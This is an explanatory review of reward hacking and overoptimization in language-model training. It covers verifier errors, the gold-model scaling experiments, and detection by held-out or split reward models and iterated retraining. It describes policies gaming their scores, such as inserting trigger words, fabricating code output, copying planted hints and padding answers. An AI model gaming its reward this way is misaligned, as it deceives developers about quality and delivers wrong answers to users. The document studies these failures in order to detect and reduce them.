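# Reward hacking in language model training, and how held-out scoring, repetition and stock phrases reveal it

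## How language models are trained on a score, and what reward hacking is

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises its training score by exploiting errors in the scoring, without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

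Developers now train language models in much the same way, except that the model writes answers instead of steering. Training pushes up a number called the *proxy reward*. It stands for the quality developers want, called the *true reward*, which people can usually only estimate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some familiar pairs: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

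### Sampling, scoring, reinforcing

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another, so the same prompt can yield many different answers. Training on large amounts of text first sets these probabilities, and developers then adjust them in post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference tuning moves it towards answers that people like. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*RLVR*), rewards the model based on an automatic check of each answer.

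In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and each answer sampled from it is a *rollout*. A training step samples rollouts for some prompts, scores them, and changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable. The next step samples from the changed policy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the update is the same as in ordinary training on example text, except that each rollout is weighted according to its score. In effect, the policy imitates its own better-scoring answers. The procedure doesn't record why an answer scored well, so a wrong answer with a high score becomes more probable just as a right one does.

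Many language-model projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or *GRPO*, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that paper) and compares each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one answer in a group of four passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

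Trainers also track how far the policy's output distribution has drifted from the one it started with, using *KL divergence*. This is the average, over answers the policy writes now, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. It is zero when nothing has changed. If the original model opened its answers with "Certainly" one time in a hundred and the trained one always does, that word alone adds about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective as a penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, says the penalty is meant to limit *overoptimization*, which means training against a proxy past the point where the true reward peaks. However, the penalty discourages all changes to the distribution, including those that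 lead to better answers.

### Where the score comes from

For open-ended writing there is no answer key, so developers train a second model to predict what people would prefer. This is a *reward model*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which they ranked. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The usual way to turn pairs into scores, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

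P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The model can then score any text, including kinds of answer that no contractor saw.

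In the InstructGPT work, reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose data they had not been trained on. That may be near the limit, since contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but it still leaves many errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

In RLVR, the reward comes from a *verifier*, which decides whether an answer passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes several kinds of verifier. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. A test suite runs the program the policy wrote. An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict.

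All of these verifiers make mistakes, and rejecting a correct answer has a different effect from accepting a wrong one. A checker that compares strings of characters will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In one audit that the survey cites, four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Such rejections waste correct answers. The opposite mistake is an *accepted error*, or false positive, in which the verifier passes a wrong answer, such as a program that fails only on inputs the tests leave out. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including these errors.

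### When a proxy is hackable

The first formal definition dates from 2022. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) while true(π) > true(π′)

where each term is the average reward the policy earns. Moving from π to π′ would look like progress and be a loss. A proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists.

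Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room equally. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0. The proxy is hackable because the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom equally, a plan with a higher proxy reward never cleans fewer rooms than a plan with a lower one, so the proxy is safe.

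That safety depends on the robot following one fixed plan. If the robot instead chooses at random, cleaning the attic and kitchen half the time and the kitchen alone the other half, it averages 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 clean rooms. A robot that always cleans just the attic gets 1 from the proxy and 1 clean room, so the proxy again scores the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when random policies are included, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Language models are random policies because they sample their answers, so practically any imperfect score for them is hackable in this sense.

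Under this definition, a proxy can be hackable without being hacked, because the bad pair of policies only has to exist, and training may never go near it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their condition is "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) agrees and adds two requirements, that the proxy was reasonable to begin with and that there is a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what worries people who train models, since it compares the end of training with a known starting point. It still excludes runs in which the proxy rises sharply while the true reward stalls,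 which many researchers also count as reward hacking.

### Why noise is a different problem

A policy can learn the right thing from a proxy that is wrong very often. Suppose a verifier randomly passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6, down from 1 with a perfect verifier, but it still favors right answers, and the policy cannot make a wrong answer more likely to pass by writing it differently. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and learning should go in the right direction as long as the gap is positive.

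Experiments mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, where the simple formula predicts only slower learning.

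Errors that depend on a feature of the answer differ from random ones because a policy can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute the true reward at every step. They added faults to a correct verifier. Moderate random errors delayed learning but changed the final result little. They then made the verifier pass any answer that contained a chosen word.

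Gupta and Joshi report that when the trigger was "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Almost every response passed, so GRPO-style training had no differences in reward left to learn from, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", the policy began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the clean verifier. These outcomes depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict them.

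### A rising reward with falling quality

Simple arithmetic shows how a verifier's errors can hide a decline. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) sort answers into correct answers, wrong answers the verifier accepts and wrong answers it rejects. For simplicity, they assume the verifier accepts every correct answer. Two numbers then describe the policy: the share of answers accepted, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Here is an example with made-up numbers.

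| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted (the proxy reward) | 50% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Accepted errors, out of all answers | 5% | 40% |
| Correct, out of all answers (the true reward) | 45% | 40% |

The reward rose by 30 points, from 50% to 80%, but correctness fell by 5 points, which the reward alone doesn't show. If the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones had stayed at a tenth, the extra acceptances would have added 27 points of correct answers (0.9 × 30). But that share grew by 40 points across the 80% of answers now accepted, which removed 32 points (0.8 × 40). Moya and colleagues derive the same balance for continuous training, where correctness falls whenever the loss from the changing mix of right and wrong answers exceeds the gain from rising acceptance.

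The standard check for overfitting in machine learning is to test the model on prompts it has not seen. A model overfits when it fits the particular examples it trained on and does worse on new ones. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all their comparison pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping the pairs from each prompt together prevented this and improved accuracy on comparisons outside the training set.

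A policy that hacks its reward can easily pass this test. If it has learned to write a certain phrase or satisfy a shallow check, it will do so on new prompts, and the same scorer will make the same mistake. In the made-up run, the scorer would again accept about 80% of outputs on fresh prompts of the same kind.

Moya and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the model could pass by copying it. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and shown the model examples of it beforehand, so the result is weak evidence of how often models find shortcuts unaided, but it shows that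 testing on completely new prompts can fail to expose one.

Reward hacking can be exposed by a *held-out scorer*, which scores the same answers as the training scorer but whose scores are never used in training. In the digit task, a held-out scorer would check every digit. It can make mistakes, but they have to differ from the training scorer's, or it will accept the same bad answers. In the InstructGPT evaluation, OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it had not trained on, and also collected ratings from contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred the new models about as strongly as the contractors who had produced the training data did, which is some evidence that the policy had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

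Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to catch reward hacking in language models. One is the score from a held-out scorer, which can be a second reward model, a panel of judges or a stricter program.

Developers can also check for reward hacking by scoring the policy's answers with a second reward model. They can retrain the first model on fresh comparisons that include the policy's latest answers, or train two reward models on separate halves of the data. Mistakes caused by accidents of one dataset are unlikely to recur in the other, so if the policy's answers lose their high scores under the second model, the original scores probably rested on such mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of the retraining and explains that an old reward model may no longer be adequate to supervise a policy that has changed.

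Hacked answers also sometimes repeat themselves, open with the same stock phrase, or keep using one word whatever the question. These signs are easy to look for, but they are weaker evidence on their own. A policy can pick up a verbal habit and still answer correctly, as the runs with "Certainly" mostly did, and a wrong answer that passes a weak test may look ordinary. The record of training rewards cannot replace these checks, because Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete log cannot reveal accepted errors without outside information about correctness.

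## A reward model checked by a second, hidden reward model

By 2022, researchers had often seen a language model's answers get worse while the reward model's scores for them rose, but they hadn't measured the effect carefully, which would have taken a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model, called the *gold* model, in place of human raters and treated its score as the true reward.

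The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time and scored the policy's answers with the gold model as well. The gold scores affected the policy only through the comparisons used to train the proxy.

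At first, both scores rose. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues optimized the policy with either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimization.

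One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a sentence about tornadoes, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are noisy, so the researchers averaged over many prompts to get smooth curves.

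They measured how much optimization had taken place using KL divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives some intuition for this measure. If you sample until an answer falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's probability. Sampling until you get a one-in-a-thousand answer therefore gives a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 (all logarithms here are natural).

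Best-of-n sampling has a similar formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let *u* be the share that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer *n·u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie and that the same answer practically never comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that without the second assumption, the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence. If a model gives just two answers, each half the time, the real KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula should be close for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word.

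### Two curves and where they peak

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well if *d* is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, with different values for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the losses build up. The scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

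The curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β). (In one caption, Gao and colleagues label α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The following example uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
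| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Over half of the possible gain comes from the first four candidates. This fits OpenAI's report that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preferences. After the peak, the gain shrinks slowly and reaches zero only at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

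For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log *d* − β. The score peaks where this slope is zero, at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and its value there is β times *d*. The peak's position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't be right at the very start of training, because it gives an infinite slope at *d* = 0.

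The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the gold scores up to *n* = 60,000.

KL divergence works well for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

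### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, with β shrinking smoothly for both methods as the number of parameters grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the only benefit of a larger proxy was a later and higher peak.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

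Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. If so, developers could pick a reward model using an ordinary test set. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write short stories, using language models as proxies to choose the better of two stories. Some proxies reasoned before choosing and others answered immediately. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained with the immediate-answer proxies reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

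The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues tested only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Raychev and colleagues tested four sizes. With a reasoning proxy, the largest policy (8 billion parameters) peaked around training step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. With an immediate-answer proxy, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The two papers' results don't directly contradict each other, because Raychev and colleagues measured the peaks in training steps and Gao and colleagues measured them in KL divergence.

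### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, and the penalty only limited how far the policy moved. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

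Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, also found that the penalty works poorly on its own. A small penalty prevented overoptimization when they combined several proxies cautiously, for example by using the lowest of their scores. With a single proxy, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy ended up noticeably worse.

This is likely because distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to where the proxy is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of answers the reward model can score reliably, which avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than a KL penalty could. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically resetting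 the penalty to measure distance from a recent policy worked better than gradually weakening a penalty tied to the original one.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large training runs have no KL penalty. It also makes the basic objection to relying on one, that a policy confined to a small region still maximizes a flawed proxy there.

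### Why noise alone can't produce the fall

It's tempting to explain the falling gold score by saying that the proxy is noisy and that strong optimization selects for lucky errors. This does happen, but it predicts a different curve. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that both average zero. Among answers with a proxy score of *c*, the average gold score is then:

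*c* × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, answers with a proxy score of 2 have an average gold score of 1, and answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average of 2. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but the gold score never falls.

Gao and colleagues call this shortfall *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They suggest that it explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and that something else must cause the gold score's later fall.

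In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. They prove that with such noise, selecting for very high proxy scores can yield answers no better than average, because nearly all the selected answers score highly due to extreme errors. But if the noise is independent of quality, selection can't make answers worse than the starting average, because a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given proxy score. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They therefore think the decline in the 2022 experiment came from errors that depended on the quality of the answer.

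Such errors can make the gold score rise and then fall. In an invented example, one answer in a thousand is padded out to several pages, and the proxy scores these answers above everything else while the gold model scores them very low. Best-of-10 selects a padded answer only about 1% of the time, so the gold score improves, because the proxy is mostly right about ordinary answers. Best-of-1,000 selects one 63% of the time, and best-of-5,000 does so 99% of the time, so the gold score falls.

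Gao and colleagues suspect a similar mechanism, which they call *extremal Goodhart*. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even where extra length no longer helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers in other experiments, but they didn't test whether this mechanism caused the decline.

### How far to trust the gold model

The rise and fall has appeared in other setups. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and it persisted when they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, the policy's rating from its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 over the last 140 recorded steps. Over the same steps, its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These are Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses,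 and the two scales are separate.)

All of these gold models are learned and have errors too. In the riddle example, the winner among 30,000 candidates was a sentence about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge". The gold model in the 2022 experiment had the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that the gold score would not reveal. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real training. Their setup also leaves out any gap between the choices people make when labeling and what they want.

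Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much related reward models share their errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed. They made five reward models from each one for every task, giving 25 per size and task that were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. They then used one reward model to pick the best of *n* answers and had the others score the winners. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the winners scored them higher than reward models from other runs did. The difference remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

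A closely related scorer can therefore make reward hacking look milder than it is. Even reward models from separate pretraining runs shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the combined score of several reward models, the assistant policies still overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries tuned for quality still became too wordy.

The gold model of Raychev and colleagues has the same weakness. It is a 32-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family as the proxies and policies, trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It compares stories two at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for opening almost every story the same way. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The researchers also had a different, larger judge compare outputs from policies trained with the two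 kinds of proxy. It chose the outputs of policies trained with immediate-answer proxies in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

A fall in gold score is stronger evidence than a rise. If two related scorers increasingly disagree during training, at least one must be wrong about the new answers, but if they agree, they may both be right or may share an error. Comparing scores with human judgments, or with an exactly computable true reward, avoids this problem.

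### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approach the question from theory. They imagine a large collection of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability *p*. A developer has *M* comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most *K*. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain in gold score can't exceed:

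σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The bound combines two limits. The first is on how far the policy may move. A policy that initially has no information about the scores can gain at most σ√(2*K*) by moving a KL divergence of *K*. This maximum gain is proportional to *d*, like the early part of the 2022 best-of-n curve.

The second limit comes from the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the developer has no information about the rest. On average, at most 2*pM* of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect choice among them gains only about σ√(2 log(2*pM*)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly as the number of draws increases.

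The paper also shows that a developer can get close to this upper bound. The developer takes about √(2*M*) answers and compares every pair, which uses up the *M* comparisons and reveals the complete ranking. The developer then chooses the highest-ranked answer that fits the prompt, as far as the KL limit allows. When *M* and *K* are large, this method comes within a factor of √2 of the upper bound.

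The KL limit should therefore grow like the logarithm of *pM*. A smaller limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one only adds room to exploit the proxy's errors. If *p* is 10% and there are 10,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at a KL divergence of 7.6, and the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, they meet at 12.2 and the ceiling is 4.9, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about a quarter. For best-of-n sampling, where KL divergence is close to log *n* − 1, *n* should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

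Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proxies came from a different model family, which should reduce shared errors. The researchers trained them on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. The √(log *M*) curve also fitted well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking. The researchers report no threshold like the one found near 2,000 comparisons in 2022, possibly because their proxies started from much better language models.

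The exact form of the curve is less certain. A curve in plain log *M* explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than √(log *M*) when the labels were noisy. The predicted form had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Each larger dataset also covered more prompts, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

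The theory also doesn't explain the fall in gold score. It sets a ceiling where a policy that made the best possible use of the comparisons would level off as *K* grew. The decline in the 2022 curves comes from the errors of actual reward models, which the formula leaves out. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They trained no policies and collected no human ratings. They also found each peak from the gold scores, so a developer deciding when to stop optimizing against a particular reward model still needs a held-out scorer.

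## Retraining the reward model on fresh data, and splitting its data in two

In the gold-model experiments, researchers could see where quality peaked because they had defined quality as the gold score. Developers who train on real human preferences have no gold score, and paying people to rate every version of the policy is slow and expensive. But they do have human comparisons, and in 2022 and 2023 Anthropic and Meta described two ways to make better use of them. A developer can train two reward models on separate parts of the comparisons and use one to check the other, or keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them.

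### Training on one half and checking with the other

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split the comparison data for an early chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic into two equal halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained the policy to raise the first model's score and used the second only to score the policy's answers during training. A gap between the two scores would expose errors learned from one half alone.

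The researchers used seven sizes of policy and reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, and the first model's average was higher. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

This is milder than the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues reported. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Anthropic's policies improved under both reward models, with the problem appearing only as a growing gap between the scores. In these runs the policy could write at most 32 tokens per answer, compared with 128 in the rest of the project, which may have helped because it left little room for padding.

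Splitting also leaves each reward model with half the data. Coste and colleagues, who combined several reward models, trained each one on the full dataset because models trained on less data have a higher validation loss and perform worse. A developer could merge the halves for the final run, but would then have no held-out half for checking that run.

### Collecting labels on the latest answers

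A split can show that the policy is exploiting the reward model, but it doesn't correct the reward model. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because they had seen too few very good answers. When both answers in a pair scored highly, the models were worse at predicting which one people would choose. The team therefore began a cycle that it repeated roughly every week:

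1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Ask people to compare pairs of that policy's answers.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train a new reward model.
4. Train a new policy against the new reward model, and start again.

Suppose the old reward model overrates answers that end with a cheerful summary, and the policy has learned to add one almost everywhere. If only one answer has the summary in some of the new pairs, and people often choose the other answer, the new reward model learns to stop rewarding the summary. But if both answers in every new pair have a summary, the new reward model can't learn from people's choices whether the summary helps.

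The new pairs therefore need variety. Bai and colleagues were concerned that reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, so they collected comparisons from several snapshots and rounds at once. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) paired answers from two versions of the model and varied how randomly the models sampled.

Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this cycle, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies with identical settings, differing only in their reward models' data. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The second's learned from an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the original models, best-of-n sampling and the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred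 the second policy, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data.

One problem came from the labeling task itself, and more labels of the same kind would not have solved it. For the harmlessness data, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and pick the *more* harmful of two answers. These choices showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The policy could get a very high harmlessness score by simply refusing. Bai and colleagues concluded that they should have people pick the best answer instead.

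Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. They explained that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on, so each new version needed comparisons of the latest model's answers. They also kept public preference datasets in the reward model's training data, partly because they hoped this would prevent reward hacking.

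They also scored the policy with a separate, more general reward model trained on public preference data. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models, and suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. This is only modest reassurance, because their own reward models were also trained partly on public preference data and may have had some of the same errors.

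### How far repeated retraining helps

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated the cycle in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human annotators. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters on these labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

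They compared training the reward model on all the comparisons so far, on only the latest 1,000, and on a sample of 1,000 drawn from all rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high KL divergence with all three methods, as long as the policy restarted from its original version each round.

Two of the three methods never used more than 1,000 comparisons at a time, so the improvement can't be due only to extra data. This agrees with Anthropic's controlled comparison. More data also helped, since keeping all of it gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from all rounds was only slightly better than using the latest batch.

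Restarting the policy each round also helped. With the same method of choosing data, policies that restarted improved every round. But when Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. The researchers attribute this failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A corrected reward model can only reinforce good answers that the policy still sometimes writes. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the trained policy worked better on average, but did not fix the worst runs.

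For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which revealed a part of the problem that the averages didn't show. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions grew again at high KL divergence.

These models are very small, and the first reward model was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, so a weak first round may have made the later gains look larger than they would be in a well-funded project.

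### Updating without new labels

Frequent retraining takes a lot of resources. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose a method that takes fewer, in which the reward model adapts after every training step. The reward model receives both the text of an answer and the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing the answer. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. Only this component and the final scoring layer change during training.

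For each prompt, the method takes the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and retrains the model on that pair with the higher-scored answer as the winner, so it needs no new human labels. A second term in the objective pushes the scores within a group further apart, because they tend to bunch together late in training. Huang and colleagues report that adding the method to a standard training algorithm raised the win rate by between 5.2% and 8.0% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on a summarization task.

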